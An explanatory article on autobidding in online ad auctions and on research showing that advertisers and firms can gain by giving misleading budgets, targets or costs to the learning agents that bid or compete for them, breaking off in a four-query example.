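# What autobidding research shows about stating goals to AI agents that compete with one another

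## How a stated goal becomes a bid

Autobidding is buying online advertising through software that places the bids. Search engines and social networks auction advertising space each time someone runs a search or opens a page. Advertisers used to set their bids by hand, for example one price for each group of search keywords. With autobidding, they state a goal, such as a budget or an acceptable cost per sale, and the software calculates a separate bid for every auction. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google (2024), calls autobidding a critical tool for many advertisers.

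Economists call the advertiser a principal, meaning a person or firm that has someone else act for it, and the software its agent. The platform, the company that runs the auctions, often supplies the agent, though other firms also sell agents.

### From the form to the bill

An online shoe shop is willing to pay up to $10 in advertising, on average, for each pair it sells. It opens a Google Ads campaign, picks the "Target CPA" strategy, and enters a target of $10 and a daily budget. CPA stands for cost per acquisition, and an acquisition is a sale, a sign-up or whatever else the advertiser counts. According to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, the software then tries to get as many sales as the budget allows at an average of $10 each. Some sales will cost more and some less.

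Later that day a person searches for "running shoes". The literature calls this search a query, and the chance to show this person an ad is for sale. The shop's agent estimates how likely this person is to buy after a click. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists the evidence that goes into the estimate, including the device, the city, the time of day and the exact words of the search. If the estimate is 5%, then at the shop's stated $10 a sale, a click is worth 50 cents. The agent multiplies that 50 cents by a factor and submits the result as its bid.

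Google combines the bid with the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and several other factors into a score called Ad Rank, so the highest bid does not automatically win. An ad must also clear a minimum score to appear at all. These scores also determine what an advertiser pays. In the simplified example in Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results. Only the first two qualify. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough to beat 50, and the advertiser with 50 pays just enough to meet the minimum of 40. If the person clicks, the shop pays for the click whether or not the person buys anything.

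### First-price and second-price auctions

Most of the theory uses simpler rules, under which the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

Suppose a click is worth $2.00 to the shop and the highest rival bid is $1.20. In a first-price auction, a bid of $2.00 wins but earns the shop no profit, because it pays the click's full value. A bid of $1.21 also wins and earns 79 cents. So the shop does better by bidding below its value, but how far below depends on a guess about the rival's bid, since $1.21 would have lost to a bid of $1.50.

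Under second-price rules, the shop wins with the same $2.00 bid but pays $1.20, a gain of 80 cents. Cutting the bid to $1.50 changes nothing, and cutting it to $1.00 loses the click and the 80-cent gain. Bidding above $2.00 doesn't help either. If the rival bids $2.30, a bid of $2.50 wins the click at a loss of 30 cents. The shop's bid determines only whether it wins, since the rival's bid sets the price. The shop wants to win whenever that price is below $2.00 and lose whenever it is above, so it can bid exactly $2.00 without knowing what the rival will bid.

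*Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) uses the standard definition of a truthful auction, in which bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the others do (a dominant strategy) for a bidder who wants to maximize value minus payment. This definition covers someone who bids directly and cares about profit, so it guarantees nothing for someone who states a goal to software that then bids.

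Real platforms fit the two models loosely. Google's search pricing resembles the second-price rule, since the winner pays what it takes to beat the next advertiser. But quality also affects the ranking, several positions are sold at once, and Google notes that advertisers further down the ranking influence the price too. Aggarwal and colleagues report that Google's ad exchange moved to first-price auctions in 2019 and that Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020. Results for both formats therefore matter in practice.

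### What an advertiser can ask for

Three kinds of goal recur in the research. A budget caps total spending. A target cost per acquisition (tCPA) caps the average cost of a sale. A target return on ad spend (tROAS) sets a minimum average revenue per dollar of advertising, which is useful when sales differ in value. A shop that wants $5 of sales for each $1 spent enters 500%. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) points out that raising a tCPA loosens the agent's constraint, as does lowering a tROAS. Advertisers mostly use tCPA for outcomes that are hard to price, such as app downloads, and tROAS for outcomes already measured in money.

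None of the three goals specifies what the advertiser wants to maximize within the limit. A profit maximizer wants the largest difference between value and payment. A value maximizer wants as much value as its budget or target allows and does not count unspent money as a gain. Aggarwal and colleagues write both objectives as value − λ × payment, with λ = 1 for the profit maximizer and λ = 0 for the value maximizer.

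A hypothetical day for the shoe shop shows how much this matters. The shop can bid on four kinds of search, each of which would bring it 100 clicks if it won, in second-price auctions where rivals' bids set the prices.

| Search | Chance of a sale per click | Price per click | Sales | Total cost | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy trail shoes" | 10% | $0.50 | 10 | $50 | $5 |
| "running shoes" | 5% | $0.60 | 5 | $60 | $12 |
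| "marathon training" | 4% | $0.80 | 4 | $80 | $20 |
| "shoe repair" | 2% | $0.60 | 2 | $60 | $30 |

With a target of $10 a sale and a budget too large to limit it, the agent buys the first three groups and gets 19 sales for $190, exactly $10 each. It pays $20 a sale for the "marathon training" clicks, twice the target, because the cheap sales from "buy trail shoes" bring the average down. Adding "shoe repair" would push the average to nearly $12, so the agent stops there.

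Now suppose each sale is worth $15 to the shop. A profit maximizer would buy only the first two groups and make a profit of $115. The tCPA agent is a value maximizer, so it also buys the third group to get four more sales. That group costs $80 and brings in $60, which reduces the shop's profit to $95.

*Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) considers why a firm that cares about profit would use a tCPA form. It reports two usual answers: many advertisers really do pursue volume under a spending rule, and a single target takes less effort to set and check than many separate bids. The paper adds a third, that the platform might change its auction rules after seeing the bids. It also shows, in a simple model with fixed rules, that a profit maximizer loses nothing by using the form if it chooses the target that makes the agent's bids match what a sale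 is worth. In the example, any target from $7.34 up to just under $10 makes the agent stop after "running shoes".

### One multiplier for every auction

The factor the agent applied to its 50 cents is the same in every auction. Under this policy, called uniform bidding, the agent computes what each query is worth on the stated terms and bids a constant multiple of that value. The agent could set each bid separately, but in a truthful auction no more complex policy does better.

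The reason is that in a second-price auction the agent's bid does not affect the price it pays. Rivals' bids set the price of each query, and the agent only decides which queries to buy. It does best by buying those with the lowest cost per expected sale first, until it reaches its budget or average-cost limit. In the table, this puts the cutoff somewhere between $20 and $30 per expected sale. To buy exactly the queries below a cutoff of, say, $25, the agent bids $25 times the chance of a sale, which gives bids of $2.50, $1.25, $1.00 and $0.50. The first three exceed the prices in the table and the last does not. Relative to the $10 target, the multiplier is 2.5, and the shop pays 60 cents for the "running shoes" click, which is worth 50 cents on the stated terms.

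Aggarwal and colleagues derive the rule with linear programming. Each query has a price p and a chance q of producing a sale, and T is the target cost per sale. The agent maximizes total expected sales subject to total cost being at most T times total expected sales. That constraint has a weight α, the number of extra sales that one more dollar of slack would buy. A query is worth buying when q + α(Tq − p) is at least zero, which rearranges to p ≤ (T + 1/α)q. So the agent bids (T + 1/α)q, the same multiple of q on every query. If the agent has a budget but no target, the multiple is 1/α. The derivation assumes that each query is small relative to the total. The agent has to estimate α from past data because it cannot see the day's prices in advance.

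The term 1/α cannot be negative, so the multiplier on the target is never below 1. *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (2022) states that this holds whatever rivals bid, when a return target is the only limit. A budget that runs out first can force the multiplier below 1.

The argument does not hold in first-price auctions, because the winner pays its own bid. A multiplier of 2.5 would have the agent pay $25 for every sale, including those available for $5. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) shows that a tCPA agent restricted to uniform bidding in a first-price auction, with no budget limit, should set its multiplier to 1. An agent free to vary its bids can do better by bidding just above its rivals on each query.

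### Goals first, then the agents settle

So far, this section has treated rivals' bids as fixed. In practice, many rivals are also agents, bidding toward goals set by their own principals. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, describe three layers: advertisers who state goals, agents who bid on their behalf, and the auctions where the queries are sold. Advertisers never bid in the auctions themselves, so they can affect the outcome only through what they tell their agents.

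Suppose a rival shop raises its budget, and its agent pushes the price of "running shoes" clicks from 60 to 90 cents. The shoe shop's three groups now average more than $11 a sale. Its agent has to lower its multiplier until it loses the "marathon training" clicks, which brings the average down to $9.33. The agent that wins those clicks now has a different average too, so it also adjusts. The agents are in equilibrium when these adjustments stop because each agent's bids are already the best it can do for its stated goal, given the others' bids.

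Alimohammadi and colleagues model this as a two-stage game. Principals state their goals first, and then the agents reach an equilibrium for those goals. When one principal changes its stated goal, every agent may bid differently, not just its own. The researchers justify the model by arguing that agents respond quickly to any change, so the market should spend most of its time at or near equilibrium. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* partly supports this. It says that Google's bidding software reacts to a new target in real time, but it also tells advertisers to wait one or two conversion cycles (the usual delay between a click and a sale) before judging the results. Even if each agent reacts quickly, the agents together may not return to equilibrium quickly. Mehta and Perlroth cite a proof that finding an equilibrium among several tCPA bidders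 is PPAD-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method and computer scientists doubt that one exists. The two-stage model is a reasonable simplification, but it assumes that the agents reach equilibrium.

Another line of research drops that assumption and looks at how agents learn. Researchers usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned with the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret agent's average regret per auction shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it does at least as well as if it had repeated the best single action.

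Simple rules can achieve this. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one, from a 2019 paper by Balseiro and Gur, for a profit maximizer with a budget. An agent with $110 for 1,100 auctions should spend 10 cents per auction on average. It lowers its multiplier slightly whenever it pays more than 10 cents and raises it whenever it pays less, though never above 1. Over m auctions, the regret of this rule grows no faster than √m. With 100 times as many auctions, the bound is only 10 times as large, so the average loss per auction keeps falling.

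That guarantee assumes that values and prices come from a fixed distribution, as if rivals were not responding. It covers only one agent's results, and a market full of no-regret agents may or may not settle into an equilibrium.

### What advertisers enter now

Google currently offers four automated strategies of this kind. Two take only a budget and maximize either the number of sales or their total value, and the other two add a tCPA or a tROAS target. The advertiser also has to report which events count as sales and, for the value-based strategies, what each sale is worth. Google sets the bid in every auction. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* describes a campaign type in which the advertiser supplies an objective, creative material and hints about the audience, and Google's software handles the audiences, the budget split and the versions of the ad as well as the bids. For search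 campaigns, Google also offers features that match ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, write ad text and choose the page a click leads to.

Meta offers similar options. Its developer page *Bid Strategy*, updated in June 2026, lists a cost cap, a bid cap, a minimum return on ad spend, and a lowest-cost option in which Meta bids freely within the budget. Meta does not guarantee that it will keep to a cost cap. According to its *Bidding overview*, Meta calculates an "effective bid" from the chosen strategy, the stated amount, and the probability of the desired result.

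The target an advertiser enters matters more than it did a few months ago. Until this summer, a Google campaign with a limited budget could beat its target, for example by getting sales at $5 each when the target was $10. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* announced that from 17 August 2026 such campaigns would deliver closer to the stated $10, and told advertisers who wanted to stay at $5 to enter $5 as their target. Google generally advises advertisers to enter an accurate target that reflects their business goals.

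Alimohammadi and colleagues find that in some markets an advertiser gets more by understating its budget or its target, even when the auction is truthful. This is surprising because the agent bids as well as it can for whatever number it gets, so a shop that knows what it will pay for a sale would seem to have no reason to enter a different number.

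## Why misleading an obedient agent can pay

Rivals' agents adjust to the shoe shop's bids, so the shop can change how they bid by entering a different target. A false target makes the shop's own agent bid somewhat wrongly for its true goal, but the shop can still do better than it would with its true target if the other agents respond in ways that help it.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study this problem without the advertising detail. In their model, each principal i has private information sᵢ, such as what it costs to make a product. It reports a value pᵢ to its agent, and pᵢ may or may not equal sᵢ. The agents then play the same game for T rounds. In each round every agent chooses an action, sees what the others chose, and adjusts its play to do well by the payoffs its principal reported. The principal cares about its true average payoff:

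Uᵢ = (1/T) × the sum over all rounds of uᵢ(sᵢ, actions in that round)

The formula uses the true sᵢ, so the reports matter only because they change the actions. Choosing what to report is itself a game among the principals, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. They call it manipulation-free if honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no principal can gain by changing its own report while the others stay honest.

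Each agent in this model is a no-regret agent. Its guarantee holds only against what the other agents actually played, not against what they would have played if it had received a different report.

### Two firms that understate their costs

Kolumbus and Nisan's main example is Cournot competition, a standard model of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Two firms sell the same product, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs 1/2 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns a profit of q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − 1/2).

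Each firm reports a unit cost to its agent, which then chooses the output. With a reported cost of x₁, firm 1's agent maximizes q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − x₁), so its best output is (1 − q₂ − x₁)/2. Firm 2's agent follows the same rule with x₂. Solving the two equations together gives the agents' equilibrium:

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3

If both firms report the true cost of 1/2, each agent produces 1/6. The price is 2/3, which is 1/6 above cost, so each firm earns 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

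Now suppose firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8 while firm 2 reports honestly. Firm 1's agent treats each unit as cheaper to make than it is and raises output to 1/4. This pushes the price down, so firm 2's agent cuts its output to 1/8. The price settles at 5/8, which is 1/8 above the true cost, and firm 1 earns a profit of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32.

Firm 1 gains only because firm 2's agent cuts its output. If that agent had stayed at 1/6, the price would have fallen to 7/12 and firm 1 would have earned only 1/48, less than it earns by being honest.

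The false cost keeps firm 1's agent at an output of 1/4. If the agent had the true cost, it would cut back to 3/16, its best output against a rival producing 1/8. Firm 2's agent would expand in response, and both would return to 1/6.

Substituting the two outputs into firm 1's true profit shows why 3/8 is the best lie. If firm 2 is honest, that profit is x₁(3/2 − 2x₁)/9, which is zero at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 3/4 and peaks halfway between them, at 3/8. Any report between 1/4 and 1/2 earns firm 1 more than the truth, but a report below 1/4 earns it less. Firm 1 therefore needs a fair idea of demand and of its rival's cost, or its report may be too low.

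Firm 2 can do the same. Setting the derivative of firm 1's true profit to zero gives its best report against any x₂, which is (2 − x₂)/4. Firm 2's best report is likewise (2 − x₁)/4. If firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2's best reply is 13/32, about 0.41. Firm 1 then does best with about 0.40, and the reports converge to 2/5 each. At that point each agent produces 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each firm earns 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50.

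| Reported costs (firm 1, firm 2) | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 (0.028) | 1/36 (0.028) |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 (0.031) | 1/64 (0.016) |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 (0.020) | 1/50 (0.020) |

Both firms now earn less than when both were honest, and neither can fix this alone, because a firm that goes back to reporting 1/2 while its rival stays at 2/5 earns even less, about 0.018. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by lying but both do worse when both lie. Buyers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

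Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this pattern holds for any two firms with linear demand and constant unit costs, as long as both keep producing. A firm with a large enough cost advantage can instead use a false report to push its rival out of the market. Suppose firm 1's true unit cost is 0.3 and firm 2's is 0.6. With honest reports, firm 1 earns about 0.111 and firm 2 sells very little. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, firm 1 reports 0.2 and its agent produces 0.4. The price is then 0.6, which equals firm 2's cost, so firm 2 cannot profit from selling anything, and firm 1's profit rises to 0.12.

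Honesty is an equilibrium in this family of games in only two situations. In one, at least one firm produces nothing even when both are honest, so there is no competitor to influence. In the other, both firms have zero costs and so cannot report lower costs.

### The advantage of moving first

In the Cournot game, a firm's best output depends on what its rival does. One might expect honesty to be safer for a player with a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do. Kolumbus and Nisan show that it isn't, using a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the row player's true payoffs are these:

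| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom gives the row player one more than Top, whichever column the other player chooses. The column player does better with Left against Bottom and with Right against Top. If both players report their payoffs honestly, the row player's agent learns to play Bottom, the column player's agent learns to respond with Left, and the row player gets 2. The row player would prefer Top and Right, which gives it 3, but its agent will not keep playing Top if it has the true payoffs.

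So the row player reports that Top and Left is worth 5 instead of 1. Bottom is then no longer dominant in the game the row player's agent plays. On average, that agent plays Top half the time, and the column player's agent plays Right three quarters of the time. The row player's true payoff rises from 2 to 3. If the row player reports ever larger values, the column player's agent plays Right almost always, and the row player's true payoff approaches 3.5.

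The column player can then gain by misreporting one of its own payoffs. As both players push their false reports towards the limit, play approaches Top and Right, and the payoffs approach 3 for the row player and 4 for the column player, which is more than either gets when both report honestly. The meta-game has no exact equilibrium because a slightly more extreme report can always do a little better, but Kolumbus and Nisan show that reports can come as close to one as desired.

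Economists call the row player's gain a Stackelberg, or first-mover, advantage. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to an action, and the other sees it and picks its best reply. The first player can benefit from an action that would be a mistake in simultaneous play, because the action changes how the other player responds.

Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many actions in which one player has a dominant strategy. That player gains by misreporting if the Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest one and the player can report a wide enough range of payoffs. In the proof, the player reports payoffs that make its Stackelberg action dominant. Its agent soon plays only that action and the rival's agent learns the best reply, which produces the Stackelberg outcome even though the agents move at the same time in every round. The firm that reported 3/8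 in the Cournot game got the same advantage, since its output of 1/4 is what it would choose if it could move first.

The condition about the range of reports matters in practice because a principal may be unable to describe the false goal it needs on a form that accepts only a few numbers. But Kolumbus and Nisan find that one false number is enough in games with two actions per player.

### When strategic reports cancel out

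Misreporting can also leave everyone no better or worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan show this with a version of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins when the coins match, getting 2 for two heads and 1 for two tails. The column player wins when the coins differ, getting 3 if it shows heads and 1 if it shows tails. The loser gets −1.

No fixed choice is stable in this game, so the agents end up mixing heads and tails. With honest reports, the row player averages 1/5 a round and the column player 1/3.

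Suppose the row player tells its agent that two heads are worth 1 instead of 2. The row player's agent still shows heads two thirds of the time, but the column player's agent now shows heads half the time instead of two fifths. Two heads come up more often, and the row player's true average rises to 1/3.

It seems odd that the false report changes the behaviour of the rival's agent but not the average behaviour of the agent that received it. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's frequencies must leave the other agent indifferent between its two actions, or the other would stop mixing. So each player's report determines how often the other player's agent shows heads.

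If both principals misreport strategically, the meta-game settles with the row player reporting 3 instead of 2 and the column player reporting 1/3 instead of 3. Their true payoffs are then 1/5 and 1/3, the same as if both had reported honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-by-two game of this type, which they call opposing-interests games.

Under honest reports, the column player's agent shows heads 2/5 of the time, which gives the row player an average of 1/5 whatever its own agent does. In the strategic equilibrium, the row player's agent shows heads 2/5 of the time, which makes the row player's average the same whatever the column player's agent does. That average must also be 1/5, because both results cover the case where each agent shows heads 2/5 of the time.

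Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated this game for 50,000 rounds, with agents that use a common learning rule called multiplicative weights. The agents' behaviour kept cycling, but with honest reports the column player's agent showed heads 40.5% of the time overall, close to the predicted 40%.

Strategic reporting lowered both principals' profits in the basic Cournot example, raised both payoffs in the game with a dominant strategy, and changed neither payoff in matching pennies. So we can't predict whether lying will hurt principals just from knowing that they have a reason to lie.

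### Owners and managers

Economists found the same logic in human organizations decades earlier. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, analysed bargaining between adversaries who watch each other and consider the expectations their actions create. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Schelling with the idea that a player can do better in a game by using a commitment device, such as delegation. A player who has an agent play the game, with an irreversible instruction to use a certain strategy, is committed to that strategy. Rivals have to respond to the instruction, even if the player would later like to change it.

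In the 1980s economists applied this to firms whose owners hire managers. Vickers (1985) studied managers whose pay rewards output as well as profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) let each owner choose a weight α, and the manager then maximizes α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue. One might expect an owner who cares only about profit to set α = 1.

In Cournot competition, owners set α below 1. Revenue does not subtract production costs, so a manager with this contract acts as if the unit cost were α times its true value. If the true cost is 1/2 and α is 3/4, the manager behaves like an agent whose principal reported a cost of 3/8. With the demand and costs from the example above, Fershtman and Judd's formulas give an equilibrium α of 4/5, equivalent to a reported cost of 2/5, and each firm earns a profit of 1/50. Kolumbus and Nisan do not cite this literature,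 but their Cournot results match it exactly.

The older work also shows that the best lie can go in the other direction. Fershtman and Judd consider firms that sell similar but not identical products and compete on price instead of quantity. If one firm raises its price, its rival's best response is to raise its own. Owners therefore want managers to price less aggressively, and they set α above 1, which makes costs seem higher than they are.

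Suppose each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and each unit again costs 1/2. Managers who maximize profit both charge 1, and each firm earns 0.25. In equilibrium, owners set α at about 1.14, so managers act as if each unit cost about 0.57. They charge about 1.05, and each firm earns about 0.26. This time the firms gain and buyers pay more. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also concluded that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

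The difference between the two cases depends partly on what owners can write into the contract. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, find that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether managers compete in prices or in quantities. With linear demand and constant costs, owners have enough control if they can base a manager's objective on the rival's profit as well as the firm's own.

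Distorting a manager's goal is a problem of markets with a few large firms. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so it wants its manager to maximize profit. Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion also disappears as the number of Cournot competitors grows without limit. Uncertainty about costs tends to reduce it too, because a distorted contract can be badly wrong for the actual costs, unless the firms' costs move together.

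### Can a secret instruction commit anyone?

Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the rival manager's contract. But most contracts are private, and so are the numbers advertisers enter into their bidding software. An instruction would seem unable to influence a rival that cannot see it.

The Cournot example supports this objection. Suppose the two agents choose their outputs once, without seeing each other's instructions or past behaviour. Firm 2's agent expects firm 1 to be honest and produces 1/6. If firm 1 secretly reports 3/8, its agent produces 11/48. Firm 1 then earns about 0.024 instead of 0.028, because the lie makes its own agent produce too much without changing firm 2's output.

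It isn't enough for firm 2 to expect the lie. If firm 2's agent produced 1/8 because it expected firm 1 to produce 1/4, firm 1 would do better by secretly telling its agent the truth. Its agent would then produce 3/16, and firm 1 would earn about 0.035. Since firm 2 can work this out, it has no reason to expect 1/4.

Katz (1991) generalized this argument in *Game-Playing Agents*. As Koçkesen and Ok (2002) summarize it in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes whether players delegate under secret contracts or don't delegate at all. They note that this casts doubt on much of the applied work on delegation, since outsiders usually cannot see the contracts.

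Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as motivating effort, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most cases. When they fail, terms that a principal adds only to motivate its agent or to share risk can also commit the agent in its dealings with others.

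Koçkesen and Ok argue that secret contracts can also matter because outsiders may see that someone has hired an agent even if they cannot see the contract. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and if the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. If the second player bargains in person, it accepts $1 because that is better than nothing. But it could instead hire an agent who earns a fee only by rejecting $1 or accepting $5.

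The first player sees the agent but not the contract. It can reason that nobody would pay for an agent that accepts $1, so the contract must make the agent reject low offers, and it offers $5. This works if hiring the agent costs less than $4 in total and the second player cannot renegotiate the contract once bargaining starts. It also depends on how the first player interprets an unexpected agent, since it may still offer $1 if it thinks the second player hired the agent by mistake. Inferences like this are harder to draw in advertising, where nearly everyone delegates and the decision to delegate reveals little.

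### What learning agents change

Kolumbus and Nisan's agents avoid the problem because they play many times. Firm 2's agent never learns what firm 1 reported, but it sees how much firm 1 produces. In the Cournot market it could work this out from the price, because total output is 1 minus the price. As firm 1's agent keeps producing more, firm 2's agent learns that it earns more by producing less. Fershtman and Judd suggested, without modeling it, that repeated play would eventually reveal managers' incentives. Kolumbus and Nisan model repeated play, and in a companion paper they find that the second-price auction also rewards misreporting to learning agents, even though people who bid directly do best by bidding their true value.

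This is a good reply to Katz when markets repeat often and agents adapt to what they see, as many ad auctions and bidding agents do. But it relies on several assumptions about time and learning.

A false report has to stay in place long enough for the later gains to cover the early losses. Suppose firm 1 switches its report to 3/8, its agent adjusts immediately, and firm 2's agent keeps producing 1/6 for 100 rounds before cutting to 1/8. Firm 1 loses about 0.0039 a round during the wait and gains about 0.0035 a round afterwards, so it needs roughly 113 more rounds to break even. Kolumbus and Nisan's theorems concern the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity, where the waiting period doesn't matter. In a short campaign, or in a market where demand keeps shifting, the losses during the wait could cancel the whole gain.

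The principal also has to keep its report unchanged. Once firm 2's agent has fallen to 1/8, firm 1 can earn more for a while by switching back to the truth, but it loses its advantage when firm 2's agent adjusts. The meta-game rules this out by allowing only one report for the whole period. Fershtman and Judd similarly assume that firms rarely change their managers' contracts. An advertiser can change a target in seconds, so whether it keeps to one depends on its own patience.

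Handing control to a machine may help people commit to a strategy. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people delegated their play to autonomous agents. Delegating worked as a commitment because participants could not change course during the game in response to what others did. Still, most participants in one set of these experiments said they would rather play for themselves, possibly because the results were very unequal.

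The agents' average play also has to settle somewhere predictable. In the three kinds of games above, no-regret agents can reach only one long-run average, so a principal can calculate what a false report will do. Many other games have several coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no agent would have done better by repeating one fixed action. For every such game, Kolumbus and Nisan construct no-regret agents whose average play alternates forever between two of these patterns. In those games, a principal cannot predict the result of a lie without knowing more about how the agents learn.

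Finally, the rival's agent has to cut its output in response. A no-regret agent does so because it responds only to what has worked so far. It does not take into account why its competitor is producing so much, and it never accepts a loss now to discourage the same behaviour later. A human manager or an agent that models its opponents might do either. If firm 2 kept its output at 1/6, misleading its own agent would reduce firm 1's profit in every round, and firm 1's best report would be its true cost of 1/2.

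## Budgets and targets: when an honest report wins less

An advertiser has much less room to lie than the principals in Kolumbus and Nisan's games, because it can report little more than a budget or a target. Alimohammadi and colleagues find that an advertiser can still gain by misreporting just one number in first-price auctions, second-price auctions and a large family of other truthful auctions.

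### What AIC requires

They test whether auctions have a property called auto-bidding incentive compatibility (AIC). An auction is AIC if, in every equilibrium of the two-stage game, an advertiser with any true budget does at least as well by stating it as by stating any other budget, and the same holds for targets. The advertiser is a value maximizer, so its payoff is the total value it wins, or minus infinity if it breaks its true budget or target. Overstating risks that infinite loss, so the lies worth studying are mostly understatements.

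In an AIC auction, honesty has to be optimal in every equilibrium of the whole game, which is a strict requirement. After a given set of reports, the agents may be able to settle in several different ways. An equilibrium of the whole game specifies how they settle after each possible report, including reports that nobody makes. Honesty therefore has to be optimal even in an equilibrium that may pair the honest report with its worst outcome and a false report with its best.

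An auction's truthfulness concerns only those who bid directly, and it neither implies AIC nor follows from it. The second-price auction is truthful but not AIC. The first-price auction is AIC if agents have to bid uniformly, even though it isn't truthful.

### How two advertisers divide the queries

Equilibria are hard to find when agents compete for a few large queries, because an agent's winnings jump each time its bid passes a rival's. Alimohammadi and colleagues avoid this problem with a continuous-query model, in which each query is a negligible part of the total.

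Two advertisers with budgets B₁ and B₂ compete in second-price auctions. Each agent bids its advertiser's value for the query, v₁ or v₂, times a multiplier, μ₁ or μ₂. Advertiser 1 wins a query when μ₁v₁ > μ₂v₂, so it wins every query whose ratio v₁/v₂ is above the threshold r = μ₂/μ₁, and advertiser 2 wins those below it.

The budgets determine where the threshold falls. Advertiser 1 pays advertiser 2's bids on the queries it wins, so it spends μ₂ × L₂(r), where L₂(r) is the value that advertiser 2 would have got from the queries it loses. In the same way, advertiser 2 spends μ₁ × L₁(r). If both spend their whole budgets, dividing one equation by the other gives

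r × L₂(r) / L₁(r) = B₁ / B₂

Raising r directly increases the left side, which has r as a factor, but it also moves queries from advertiser 1 to advertiser 2, which shrinks L₂ and increases L₁. The second effect is usually larger, so the left side falls as r rises. In that case, a smaller stated budget means a higher threshold and fewer queries, as one would expect.

But if few queries have ratios near the threshold, L₁ and L₂ barely change, and the left side rises with r. In that range, a smaller budget corresponds to a lower threshold, so advertiser 1 wins more by understating its budget.

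### A smaller budget that buys more sales

Suppose the shoe shop competes with a general sports retailer for 7,500 clicks a day. The retailer's chance of a sale is 1% on every click. The shop's chance depends on the search, and the clicks spread evenly across each range:

| Shop's chance of a sale | Clicks |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 6,700 |
| 1% to 4% | 300 |
| 4% to 5% | 500 |

The retailer has a budget of $250 and the shop has a true budget of $120. In one equilibrium, the retailer's agent bids 20 cents on every click and the shop's agent bids $6.67 times its chance of a sale. The shop wins the clicks where that chance is above 3%, which gives it 600 clicks for $120, and 26 sales. The retailer wins the other 6,900 clicks. The shop would have made 37.5 sales from those, so its bids on them total 37.5 × $6.67, or about $250. The retailer pays that amount, which is its full budget. The equation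 holds, since 3 × 6 / 37.5 and 120/250 are both 0.48.

Now the shop states a budget of $100. In one equilibrium, the retailer bids 14.3 cents, the shop bids $7.14 times its chance, and the threshold is 2%. The shop wins 700 clicks for $100 and makes 28.5 sales, which is 2.5 more sales than before for $20 less.

The shop's multiplier is higher in the second equilibrium even though its stated budget is lower. This makes the retailer pay more, because it spends most of its money on clicks that the shop hardly wants but still bids on. The retailer then has to bid less overall to stay within $250. Its bid is the price the shop pays, which is 29% lower, while the shop's stated budget is only 17% lower.

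The equation has two more solutions for each budget, so the agents could also settle elsewhere:

| Stated budget | Sales if the threshold is below 1% | Sales if it is between 1% and 4% | Sales if it is above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 36.2 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| $100 | 34.3 | 28.5 | 19.4 |

Understating the budget helps only in the middle column, and this is true in general of the continuous model with two budgets. The left side of the equation is very large when r is near zero and falls to zero when r is large, so a smaller budget always means fewer queries at the lowest and highest solutions.

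Targets make the problem worse. For two tCPA advertisers, the left side has an extra factor, the value advertiser 2 wins divided by the value advertiser 1 wins, and the right side is the ratio of their targets. The extra factor always rises with r, so in any market where an advertiser can win more by understating its budget, an advertiser can also win more by understating its target. If the retailer's target is $4 a sale, a shop with a true target of about $5.10 can get 26 sales by stating it honestly, or 28.5 by stating about $3.80.

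### The four-query example

Alimohammadi and colleagues introduce the problem with a smaller second-price example, which needs some correction. The two advertisers value four queries as follows:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
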